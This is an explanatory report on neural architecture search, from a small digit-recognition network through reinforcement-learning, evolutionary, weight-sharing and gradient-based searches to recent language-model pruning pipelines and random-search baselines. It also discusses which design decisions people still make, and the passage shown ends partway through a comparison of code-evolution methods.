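# Human-Guided and Autonomous Neural Architecture Search, and Whether AI Can Direct Its Own Design

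## What does it mean to guide an architecture search?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of the structure of neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence. A search program proposes a structure, tests it, and keeps it if it does better than earlier ones. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces such attempts back to the late 1980s, though wide interest came only with a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. Throughout that history, people chose the goal of the search, which structures it could try and how it tested them. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, now make some of these choices. How far that can go depends on what choices a search involves, which a very small network can illustrate.

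### A network that reads digits

One network that recognises handwritten digits takes in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. These numbers feed 15 neurons, the network's small computing units. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight (a number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the products and a constant of its own, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1. Ten output neurons, one for each digit from 0 to 9, do the same with the 15 results. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest output.

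A network's architecture is the set of operations it contains and how they connect. This network's architecture consists of 784 inputs, one middle or "hidden" layer of 15 neurons, and ten outputs, with every neuron connected to everything in the layer before it. Each connection has a value called a weight. The 11,910 weights and the 25 constants make up the network's 11,935 parameters. Training adjusts these from random starting values, so nobody sets them by hand.

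To measure error, the training program compares the ten outputs for each picture with a perfect answer (1 for the right digit, 0 for the other nine), squares the differences and adds them up. The average of these sums over all the training pictures is one common form of the training loss. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the better direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. It never adds a neuron or a connection, so the number of hidden neurons, fifteen in this network, has to be chosen outside training.

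A low training loss may only mean that the network has memorised its pictures, so researchers hold some back. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, with the test digits written by different people. Researchers often set aside 10,000 of the training pictures as a validation set. They compare designs on the validation set and save the test set for the end, because anyone who tries hundreds of designs on the same pictures will find a few that suit those pictures by accident. A simple network of this kind reads about 95% of the test pictures correctly. A fixed task with an agreed score, like MNIST, is called a benchmark.

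Today's large models have the same ingredients at a far larger scale, but a different architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), most leading general-purpose models are based on a single design, the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism computes which parts of the input are most relevant to the part being processed, such as which words in a sentence determine its meaning.

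### The search loop

To choose between 15 neurons and 30, a person could train both versions and compare them. Architecture search automates that comparison and repeats it. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divided the procedure into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance, and later writers have largely kept this division.

1. **The space of designs.** Suppose the digit network may have one, two or three hidden layers, and each layer may have 15, 30, 60 or 100 neurons and either of two activation functions. That gives eight options per layer and 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 architectures in all. Elsken and colleagues describe such a space, in which each layer feeds only the next, as relatively simple.
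2. **The rule for choosing the next design.** The search strategy might start with ten random architectures and from then on make one change at a time to the best so far. It has to divide its effort between refining designs that already work and trying unfamiliar ones. If it settles too early, it can get stuck among mediocre designs.
3. **The test.** The program trains the chosen architecture and measures it on the validation pictures.
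4. **The decision to keep or discard.** If the score beats the best so far, the new design takes first place. Either way the score goes back to the search strategy, and the loop starts again.

White and colleagues give the exact version. A search has a search space $\mathcal{A}$, a dataset, a training procedure and a budget of time or computation, and it looks for the architecture in $\mathcal{A}$ with the highest validation accuracy that it can find within the budget. In practice most methods approximately solve

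$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ with the lowest training loss for a given architecture $a$. The left-hand part is the search, which finds the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest loss on the validation data.

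Architecture search takes a lot of computation because the problem of training a network sits inside the problem of choosing one. Taken literally, testing each new architecture requires a complete training run. With 584 tiny networks, a computer could train them all and skip the search. But one popular search space for image recognition, described by White and colleagues, holds about 10<sup>18</sup> architectures, and going through them at one per second would take some 32 billion years. So the search strategy has to be selective, and it usually relies on a proxy test, a faster substitute such as a much shorter training run. Some methods merge the choosing and the testing into one computation, but somebody still has to set them up.

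### The decisions that steer it

Once it is running, the loop needs no attention. Guidance lies in the decisions around it and inside it, and there are six.

The first is the aim, such as "highest validation accuracy." If the digit reader has to run on a very cheap chip, a designer might add a ceiling of 20,000 parameters, which rules out the version with 30 hidden neurons because it has 23,860. The search results can't show whether the ceiling was a good idea, because that depends on what the network is for.

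The search space comes next, and it limits everything after it. All 584 architectures in the example consist of fully connected layers, so the search cannot find one that uses convolutions, even though convolutions suit pictures very well. A convolution slides one small filter across the whole picture and so picks up the same stroke wherever it appears. Both surveys warn that building human knowledge into the space makes the search easier but also introduces a bias that may shut out new ideas. According to White and colleagues, a small space with many hand-picked choices yields a good design quickly, while a large one with more primitive building blocks takes longer but leaves room for something truly novel.

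Proposing designs is the part people have most readily handed to machines. A person, a simple rule, or a language model trained on thousands of papers about network design can choose which of the 584 designs the program should try next.

Guiding a search also means choosing the test, including which pictures to use, how long to train, and what difference in score counts as an improvement. Suppose the proxy test trains each network for one pass through the data, while the full test would use thirty. A small network that learns quickly may lead after one pass but fall behind after ten. The search would then select a network that does worse on the full test, and the proxy scores would not reveal the mistake.

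The budget limits how many designs a search can test and how carefully it can test each one. It can also limit who is able to run a search at all. According to Elsken and colleagues, Zoph and Le's search used 800 GPUs, the specialised chips for training networks, for three to four weeks.

Last, somebody has to notice when the search should change direction. Suppose 200 digit-recognition networks have all reached about 98% accuracy, and the last hundred brought no improvement. One could carry on, lengthen the test, add convolutions to the search space, or accept 98% and stop. This decision means reconsidering the other five, and it isn't part of the loop's four steps.

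### Who makes them

Ordinary architecture search is only partly automated. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, pointed out that the methods of the time were "not fully automated", because their search spaces took human-designed architectures as starting points. But people have never supervised these searches step by step. Bengio and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as a person who reviews and approves a system's actions before it carries them out, and nobody does that for each candidate network. People guide the search through what they fix before it starts and what they change after it ends, so the larger step towards autonomy would be to take them out of the preparation.

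*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, a system that uses a language model as an agent to guide part of the search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that makes plans towards goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The model in AgentNAS can inspect the data, propose up to eight architectures at a time, read their scores, summarise what worked, and try again or stop. It then divides the best design into replaceable parts and writes several alternatives for each. These alternatives form a new search space, in which a conventional search algorithm looks for the best combination.

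The table sets this system between the two ends of the range, with the digit network as the example at either end.

| Decision | Human-guided search | Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS | Fully autonomous search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A person asks for the best accuracy under 20,000 parameters | People set the task and the score | AI decides whether digit reading is worth improving, and in what respect |
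| Search space | A person lists the layers, widths and activation functions | The language model builds the space around its own first design | AI builds the space and rebuilds it when it proves too narrow |
| Proposals | An algorithm that a person picked | The language model at first, then a conventional algorithm | AI |
| Test | A person picks the pictures and the length of training | People fix a short test, at 30% of the training length that the model proposes | AI designs the test and judges whether to trust it |
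| Budget | A person allots the machine time | People cap each of the two searches at 160 designs; the model may end the first one sooner | AI divides its computing power among projects |
| Change of direction | A person reads the results and alters the set-up | The model revises its ideas between rounds, within a sequence of stages that people laid down | AI widens, restarts or abandons the search |

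Autonomy comes in degrees, but they can't all be ranked on a single scale. Consider two searches for a network that recognizes digits. In one, a language model picks each design from a list of 584 that a person wrote. In the other, the model writes the list and a random-number generator picks from it. The first model makes hundreds of decisions and the second makes one, but the second probably has more influence on the result, because its list determines which designs the search can find. The number of decisions a machine makes is therefore a poor measure of how much it guides the search.

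Organisations do delegate work in a rough order. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, describes how employees move from carrying out a task that someone else specified, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention. For the digit network, these would be "train the version with 30 neurons", "get the error below 2%", and "should we still be working on digits?" Anthropic reports that Claude now does well at the first two but falls well short of people at choosing goals, and that people keep an advantage, for now, in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Those judgements closely match the aim, the test and the change of direction from the list above. The account rests largely on Anthropic's internal data about its own product, but the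 division it describes is plausible, and it leaves about half of the six decisions with people.

All this is only a matter of engineering convenience when the networks just read digits. Getting better at reading digits doesn't make a network better at designing networks, so each search starts with the same level of skill as the last. But if the network being designed can itself design networks, an improved version can make the next search better.

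In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round of improving. Anthropic uses the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The word also refers to the speed of that change, which could in principle be anything from abrupt to very gradual.

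Both ideas assume that improvement continues after people stop contributing to it. Yet people might lose control of the six decisions simply because the designs become too strange or too numerous to judge. AI might then make the decisions, or nobody might. If AI makes them, the search still has a direction, though perhaps not one that people would have chosen. If nobody does, the loop keeps producing designs and retaining whatever passes an old test, for an aim that no one has reviewed since people stopped deciding.

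## How do people direct architecture search today?

In most architecture searches, an algorithm proposes the architectures and people do nearly everything else. The algorithms have changed several times since 2016, mostly to reduce the computation needed for testing. For some years researchers compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. A network trains on up to 50,000 of the pictures, and its test error is the share of the other 10,000 that it misclassifies.

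### A network that writes designs

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller generates an architecture as a sequence of choices. For each convolutional layer, it picks a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which makes 64 possible combinations per layer. Each choice feeds into the next, so the controller can learn which choices work well together.

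It learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward:

1. The controller draws eight designs. Its weights set the probability of each choice.
2. Eight GPUs train the eight networks for 50 passes over 45,000 pictures.
3. The program tests each network on 5,000 validation pictures. It takes the best accuracy from the last five passes and cubes it to get the reward.
4. The controller's weights shift so that choices that led to good rewards become more likely.

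A hundred copies of the controller ran side by side, so 800 networks were in training at any time. Cubing the accuracy spreads out the better designs: 90% and 95% become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86. The shift in step 4 follows

$$\frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{8} (R_k - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d_k),$$

where $d_k$ is one of the eight designs, $R_k$ its reward, $\theta$ the controller's weights, and $b$ a running average of earlier scores. The probability that the controller writes this design, $p_\theta(d_k)$, is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The term with $\nabla$ is the change in the controller's weights that would make those choices more likely. The bracket decides whether to make that change or its opposite. With $b$ at 0.80, a design that earns 0.86 makes all its choices a little more likely, and one that earns 0.73 makes them less likely. The rule has no idea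 which of a design's choices deserved the credit, so it needs a great many designs before the useful ones stand out.

The controller tried 12,800 architectures, and Zoph and Le steered it between runs. At first they allowed only plain convolutional layers, and the best design had an error of 5.50%. When they also let the controller choose how far each filter moves between positions, the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. For the third run they allowed pooling, which shrinks the picture by summarising small patches, but only at layers 13 and 24. They also had the controller choose 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers, and limited it to fewer filters per layer. The error fell to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which reduced it to 3.65%, compared with 3.46% for the best human design they listed.

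### One small part, repeated

People who design image networks by hand often repeat one good module many times. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) built this repetition into the search space. Their controller designs only "cells", which are small groups of connected operations, and people stack copies of them into a full network called NASNet. The controller designs two cells, a normal one and one that halves the picture's height and width. Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five choices: two inputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers picked the 13 available operations because they were common in the literature.

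A cell found on small pictures can also be used in a bigger network for bigger pictures. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, then trained the winning cells on ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best human design. Both networks were trained with "cutout", a technique invented by people that blanks out a patch of each training picture. Without cutout, the same NASNet had an error of 2.97%, so cutout lowered its error by 0.57 points, more than the 0.16 points between the two networks.

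The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU working for a day). Zoph and colleagues say the 2016 search took 28 days on 800 GPUs, or 22,400 GPU-days. The original paper gives no duration, and White and colleagues say it took two weeks, so 22,400 could be double the true figure.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept the NASNet space and replaced the controller with a much simpler rule. The program trains 100 random designs, then draws 25 of them at random and copies the most accurate. It makes one small random change to the copy, either swapping an operation or changing where an input comes from, without predicting which change will help. It trains the copy for 25 passes and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest design, even if that one is the best, which stops the search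 from narrowing too early to a few good designs.

The search ran for about seven days on 450 GPUs (about 3,150 GPU-days) and evaluated 20,000 designs. In a controlled comparison, evolution found accurate networks sooner than a reinforcement-learning controller, but the two were equally accurate by the end. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet after the researchers enlarged it until they ran out of memory. They had also tuned the search itself, choosing the numbers 100 and 25 as the best of five combinations they tried.

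### Sharing weights, and searching by gradient

All three searches trained every candidate from scratch, measured it once and threw the weights away. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) had candidates share weights instead. They built one large network that contains every design in the search space as a subnetwork. Each operation in the network has its own weights, and every design that includes the operation uses them.

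Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed while the shared weights learn from a pass over the training pictures, using a design drawn from the controller at each step. In the second, the weights stay fixed while the controller learns, for about 2,000 steps, which designs do well on validation pictures. At the end, the program draws several designs, scores them on one small batch, and retrains only the best one from scratch. The search for cells took less than half a day on one GPU, and the resulting network had an error of 2.89%.

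According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), weight sharing prevents any single design from reaching its best performance, because the same weights must also work for all the other designs. The search therefore ranks designs by how well they perform with these shared weights, which could differ from the ranking after fully training each design.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller. Ordinary training moves each weight in small steps, and there are no small steps between a convolution and a pooling operation. DARTS creates some by running all the candidate operations at once and mixing their outputs:

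$$\text{output} = s_1 o_1(x) + \dots + s_8 o_8(x), \qquad s_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}.$$

Here $x$ is the input to one connection in the cell, and $o_1$ to $o_8$ are the eight candidate operations, one of which means "no connection". Each candidate has an adjustable number $\alpha_k$, and the fraction, known as a softmax, turns these numbers into shares $s_k$ that add up to 1. All the $\alpha_k$ start at 0, so each candidate starts with a share of 1/8. If the $\alpha$ of one convolution rises to 2 while the rest stay at 0, its share becomes $e^2/(e^2+7)$, about 51%, and the others drop to about 7% each. When the search ends, each point in the cell keeps its two strongest incoming operations other than "no connection" and drops the rest.

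The problem now has the two-level form of the general search equation, with $\alpha$ as the architecture and $w$ as the weights. Solving this exactly would mean training the network to the end after every small change in $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues make do with a single training step, and adjust $\alpha$ along

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\; \alpha\big),$$

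where $\xi$ is the size of that step. Then they adjust $w$ on the training pictures and go back to $\alpha$. They knew of no proof that this settles on an answer, although in practice it did.

Liu and colleagues got better results when they fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ to separate images. When they adjusted the two in turn on all the images together, the resulting cell had an error of 4.16%, worse than the 3.29% from random search. They suspect that $\alpha$ overfitted the training images. With separate images for $\alpha$, the error was 2.76%, from four runs of one GPU-day each.

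The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The last four rows are for networks of roughly 3 to 5 million parameters trained with cutout, while Zoph and Le's network had 37 million and was trained without it. The searches also used different GPUs.

| Search | Compute for the search | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, whole networks (Zoph and Le) | Up to 22,400 GPU-days | 3.65% |
| Controller, cells (Zoph and colleagues) | 2,000 GPU-days | 2.65% |
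| Evolution, cells (Real and colleagues) | 3,150 GPU-days | 2.55% |
| Shared weights, cells (Pham and colleagues) | About 0.5 GPU-days | 2.89% |
| Gradient, cells (Liu and colleagues) | 4 GPU-days | 2.76% |

The searches that use little compute come close to those that use much more on this test, but they look a little weaker on ImageNet. Under a limit on computation meant for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet, 24.3% for the best evolved network, and 26.3% for the hand-designed ShuffleNet.

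### Counting one small space

The DARTS cell is simple enough to count. It has two inputs and four points in between, and each point takes two incoming connections from earlier places in the cell. The first point has only the two inputs to draw on, so there is one possible pair. The second picks two out of three, which gives three pairs, and the next two have six and ten. Each connection then carries one of seven operations, so every point has $7 \times 7 = 49$ ways to fill its two connections. Altogether that makes

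$$(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10) \times 49^4 = 180 \times 5{,}764{,}801 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

cells. The search designs a normal cell and a reduction cell together, so the total is the square of this, about 10<sup>18</sup>. Adding an eighth operation to the list would multiply it by more than eight.

Yet the algorithm makes only 24 decisions, choosing four pairs and eight operations for each of the two cells. People decided everything else, including stacking 20 cells to form the network, placing the reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way up, giving every point exactly two inputs, and limiting the operations to seven that image researchers already used. Attention isn't one of them, so none of the 10<sup>18</sup> designs is a transformer. The number of designs is large because a few choices multiply together, and it is a poor measure of how different the designs are.

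Later work mostly stayed within these limits. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), most gradient-based methods still limit the search to a cell to keep it tractable. The popular benchmarks also encouraged this. Jeong and colleagues point out that researchers had built these benchmarks, which provide precomputed performance, on cell spaces for image classification.

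### Attempts to widen the space

One way around this is to use smaller building blocks. AutoML-Zero, a later project by Real and others, built models from basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers. Jeong and colleagues say this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. When the search has to assemble even a convolution, nearly every random combination is useless, but the program still has to test it.

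People can also write a grammar, which is a set of rules for building networks out of parts, instead of a list of cells. A rule might let a module be a single operation, two modules in a row, or several side by side whose outputs join again. Because modules can contain modules, a few rules generate an enormous variety of shapes. The best-known space of this type is einspace. Its search tests 500 designs if it starts from a network that people made, and 1,000 if it starts from scratch. Weight sharing is hard to use in such a space, so the methods that need less compute are largely unavailable.

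The results are mixed. Jeong and colleagues collected published figures for seven unfamiliar classification tasks, taking the best einspace variant and the best of six conventional searches for each task. Einspace had the lower error on the two text tasks, including 2.08% against 7.57% on the Language task. It had the higher error on the other five, in one case 37.24% against 7.72%. This suggests that wider spaces help where the usual image-processing parts suit the data badly, and elsewhere mostly add bad designs for the search to try. Jeong and colleagues also observe that somebody still has to write the grammar.

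### Searching inside a trained language model

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch just to compare them would cost too much, so engineers start from a model that already works and search for parts of it to shrink or replace. Gu, Hu and colleagues named this approach "post neural architecture search" (PostNAS) in the title of their 2025 paper on the model Jet-Nemotron. The chip maker NVIDIA has worked on it since at least *Puzzle* (2024), a search based on distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

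People usually direct architecture search toward models that run efficiently on particular machines, which is called hardware-aware search. This practice predates the current models. The survey *Meta Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes Hardware-Aware Transformers, a 2020 search for designs that suit the speed and memory of a given device. Recent examples include *LLMForge* (2026), for models on small devices, and *DASH* (2026), a gradient-based search for models that mix types of attention, which according to its title takes minutes on one GPU. The best design depends on the aim, so NVIDIA's engineers ran more than one search for *Nemotron-Flash* (2025). Their main goal was speed, but they also searched for the design with the most ability per parameter.

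*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) illustrates what the search alters. The search started from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Guided by scores for replacing one block at a time, the search removed a different number of experts from each layer. It also replaced some attention layers with ones that need less computation because they only process nearby text. The engineers evaluated those replacements on a benchmark with long documents, because a test on short texts would barely show the effect of losing access to distant text.

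### One pipeline, decision by decision

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a recent search of this kind in enough detail to show who decided what. The starting model, or parent, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. The resulting model has 74 billion and uses 9 billion at a time.

People set the goal of finding the most capable model that would run on a personal machine in under 24 GB of memory, for one user and a text of 128,000 tokens (word fragments). They also decided what counted towards the limit. Estimated memory use is 23.83 GB without the component that processes pictures, which would add 1.68 GB.

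**The search space** is narrow. The model kept all 88 of the parent's layers, and it kept the main width so that the parent's image component would still fit. In each of the 40 expert layers, the search could choose how many of the 512 experts to keep and how wide to make them. The engineers themselves cut the number of experts in use at a time from 22 to 9. The finished model uses five expert counts and four widths. Even if those had been the only options, the 40 layers would still allow 20<sup>40</sup> designs, or about 10<sup>52</sup>.

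Earlier versions let the search vary different things. The search in *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) could vary five, including the depth of the model. *Star Elastic* (2026) introduced the method used for Bolt. In one of its searches, the engineers gave every expert layer the same width because vLLM, the program they ran the models on, couldn't handle layers of different widths.

**The proposals** come from a small network that scores every candidate size for every layer. Before the search, the program sorts the experts by importance, so that choosing 240 means keeping the top 240. Then, much as in DARTS, the model runs with a weighted mixture of all the sizes, and training gradually shifts the weights towards some of them. The search minimises

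$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta, \psi; b) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}}(\psi; b),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model, $\psi$ for those of the small network, and $b$ for the number of parameters that the engineers worked out from the memory limit. The first term measures how far the model's predictions of the next token differ from the parent's. The second is a penalty for missing the target size. It is zero within 5% of $b$, and beyond that it equals the relative error. The engineers set $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, to 1.

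Unlike DARTS, this search adjusts the architecture and the weights together on the same data, an approach that worked poorly when Liu and colleagues tried it. It is probably safer here because the search ran through 8 billion tokens of text, whereas DARTS went over a few tens of thousands of images repeatedly.

The test is therefore how closely a model imitates its parent. This takes little compute because the parent supplies the right answers, but any departure from the parent counts as an error, so the search can find a smaller model that loses little but can't identify a better one. On nine benchmarks, the average score fell from 57.58 to 54.74, measured before the engineers trained the model further.

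The run used 128 GPUs for about 64 hours, or about 340 GPU-days. The architecture was settled after the first 8 billion tokens, and most of the compute went to training on the remaining 112 billion to recover the parent model's abilities.

People also made the **changes of direction**, and one change had a larger effect than the search. The 74-billion-parameter model still took up 148 GB. The engineers then stored most of its weights at about 2 bits each instead of 16, which reduced it to 22.1 GB. Their experiments had suggested that a larger model at low precision beats a smaller one at higher precision. The target size for the search came from that finding, which the search had no way to test.

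### What people decided every time

From the controller of 2016 to the expert layers of 2026, people chose the task, the score, and the parts a design could contain. AutoML-Zero and einspace loosened the limits on parts, but people still supplied the basic operations or the rules. People also set how long each test lasted and when the search ended. In most cases they then changed the winner by adding filters, stacking more cells, or training it further, and the published result comes from that altered version.

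In each case, the machine chose among options that people had already judged reasonable. The computation required fell by a factor of several thousand between Zoph and Le's search and DARTS, but the list of human decisions hardly got shorter. Making those decisions takes skilled staff. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) credits 14 people for the architecture search, distillation and continued training behind one family of models.

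This makes it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the algorithms. If people have already removed most of the poor designs from a search space, even a crude search should find a good one. Zoph and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017, when designs picked at random from their search space were only slightly worse than those their controller chose.

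## How well does random search do?

Random search draws designs at random from the search space, tests each one, and keeps the best. It has no controller that learns from earlier results, so its score roughly measures how much the people who built the space had achieved before any search began.

### The arithmetic of random draws

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the designs in a space counts as good. One draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

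$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the best 5% of designs and 60 draws, this is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The same odds for the best 1% take 299 draws, and in general they take about $3/p$. The size of the space doesn't appear in the formula, so 60 draws work as well among 10<sup>18</sup> cells as among the 584 digit networks. (They work slightly better among the 584 if the program never draws the same design twice, with a chance of 96%.)

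This is less impressive than it sounds, because "the best 5%" is a rank, not a score. If all the designs score within a point of each other, reaching the top 5% gains very little. If only one design in a million works at all, almost all of the top 5% are failures. In that case, the important number is the fraction of designs that reach a useful score. At one in a million, random search needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

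Improvements also become rarer as a random search goes on. The $k$-th draw sets a new record only if it is the best of the first $k$. Each of those $k$ designs is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is $1/k$, ignoring ties. The expected number of records in $n$ draws is the sum of these probabilities:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

A thousand random draws produce a new best score seven or eight times on average, counting the first draw, and a million produce one about fourteen times. After 1,000 draws, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will bring no improvement, since the best of all 2,000 is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. This holds however the scores are distributed. Long stretches without improvement are therefore expected in random search, and don't by themselves mean that the search space has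 nothing better in it.

According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, random search often does well on a fixed budget partly because usually only a few of the settings matter. If a network has two settings and only one affects accuracy, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test just three values of that setting, while nine random draws test nine. This explains why random search beats a grid, but not why it should keep up with a strategy that learns from its results. In 2019 several groups tested whether it does.

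### Random search against specialised methods

Inventors of new search methods had often compared them with random search, but had tested very few random architectures. Pham and colleagues tested one, while Liu and colleagues tested eight on a language task and 24 on CIFAR-10. By the formula above, 24 draws have a 71% chance of including a top-5% design, compared with 5% for a single draw.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search, giving it about as much computation as DARTS, the gradient-based method. The first used early stopping. Each random design trained for one pass through the data, then the best quarter trained four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. Weak designs used little computation, so nine GPU-days were enough to try more than 700 designs. The second shared weights between designs,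 as Pham and colleagues had done, but drew the designs at random instead of using a controller. It then scored 5,000 more random designs with the trained weights.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Compute for the search | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 24 designs (Liu and colleagues) | 4 GPU-days | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 GPU-days | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 GPU-days | 2.85% |
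| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 GPU-days | 2.78% |

Five more runs of random search with shared weights gave errors from 2.86% to 3.00%, so DARTS probably kept a small lead. The second benchmark was predicting the next word in a collection of English text. It was scored by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly a number of equally likely next words, so lower is better. Random search with shared weights scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7, but a repeat of the random search scored 56.5, so neither method clearly won. A network designed by hand scored 54.4, better than both.

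Li and Talwalkar also tuned the random search. With DARTS's settings for the shared weights, it averaged 3.45% error over four trials on CIFAR-10. They then trained the shared weights for longer, enlarged the network and scored more designs, which lowered the average to 3.03%. These changes made more difference than replacing random search with DARTS.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, wanted to separate the search strategy from everything around it. They took eight search methods and five sets of images. For each method they drew eight designs at random from that method's own search space, trained them with that method's own recipe, and compared them with the designs from eight runs of the search. Their measure was the relative improvement in accuracy,

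$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r},$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 comparisons the searched designs did worse. The results ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%, and only one of the eight methods came out ahead on all five image sets. This was an easy standard to meet, since a search had only to beat the average random design, not the best of several.

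To find out why, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The designs classified between 96.18% and 97.56% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, with an average of 97.03%. This narrow range leaves little room for a search to improve on random choice. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reverse the order of about a quarter of all pairs of designs.

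The training recipe mattered far more. Replacing the plainest recipe with the most elaborate one raised the accuracy of eight random designs by over three points, and the best of the eight reached 98.15%, within 0.25 points of the record at the time. The researchers also filled the cells with operations they expected to do worse, such as large plain convolutions, but this shifted the distribution of accuracies by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the cell structure, which people had designed, accounted for most of the space's success.

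*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Sciuto, Yu and others, 2019) examined three methods, including DARTS and the weight-sharing search of Pham and colleagues. According to Yang and colleagues, the study found that experts had engineered the search spaces so thoroughly that any randomly selected architecture performed very well. The study recommended random search with early stopping, averaged over several runs, as the baseline.

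### Where random search falls short

Random search doesn't do this well everywhere. NASBench-101 is a benchmark that lists architectures with their measured accuracies, so researchers know the best possible result. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search tested 2,000 of these architectures and reached an average of 93.66%, against 94.18% for the best one. By the formula, 2,000 draws almost certainly include a design from the top 0.3%. Yet the gap was about half a point, more than the 0.23-point standard deviation that Yang and colleagues measured in the DARTS space. Part of the gap may come from choosing the winner by its validation score, which can favour the wrong design.

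A trained controller can also learn to propose better designs than random sampling does. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared 20 designs from a controller with 20 random ones at labelling each part of a picture by what it shows. The controller's designs reliably scored higher, both in the short test used for the search and after longer training. But training the controller had taken many tests, so a fair comparison would test the same number of random designs and use the best of them.

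The space that a language model builds in AgentNAS, described earlier, looks more like the DARTS space. Jeong and colleagues ran random search and evolution inside it on six tasks, and each method beat the other on three. They suggest that a high proportion of the candidates in the space are strong. If so, the language model has built a space in which the search algorithm can add little, as human experts did with the cell spaces.

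### Random sampling from a language model

A language model can also write the candidates itself. In "code evolution", a model rewrites earlier programs, a checker scores the results, and the system picks which programs the model rewrites next. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has improved several mathematical records. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the elaborate selection method contributes in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

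They took nine problems from the work on AlphaEvolve. One asks for 26 circles that fit into a square without overlapping and have the largest possible sum of radii. A program has to output the positions and sizes, and a checker can verify them automatically. Each method could spend $20 per problem on Google's Gemini 2.5 models:

- ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, keeps several populations of programs and chooses which to develop further. It got through 500 to 800 rounds.
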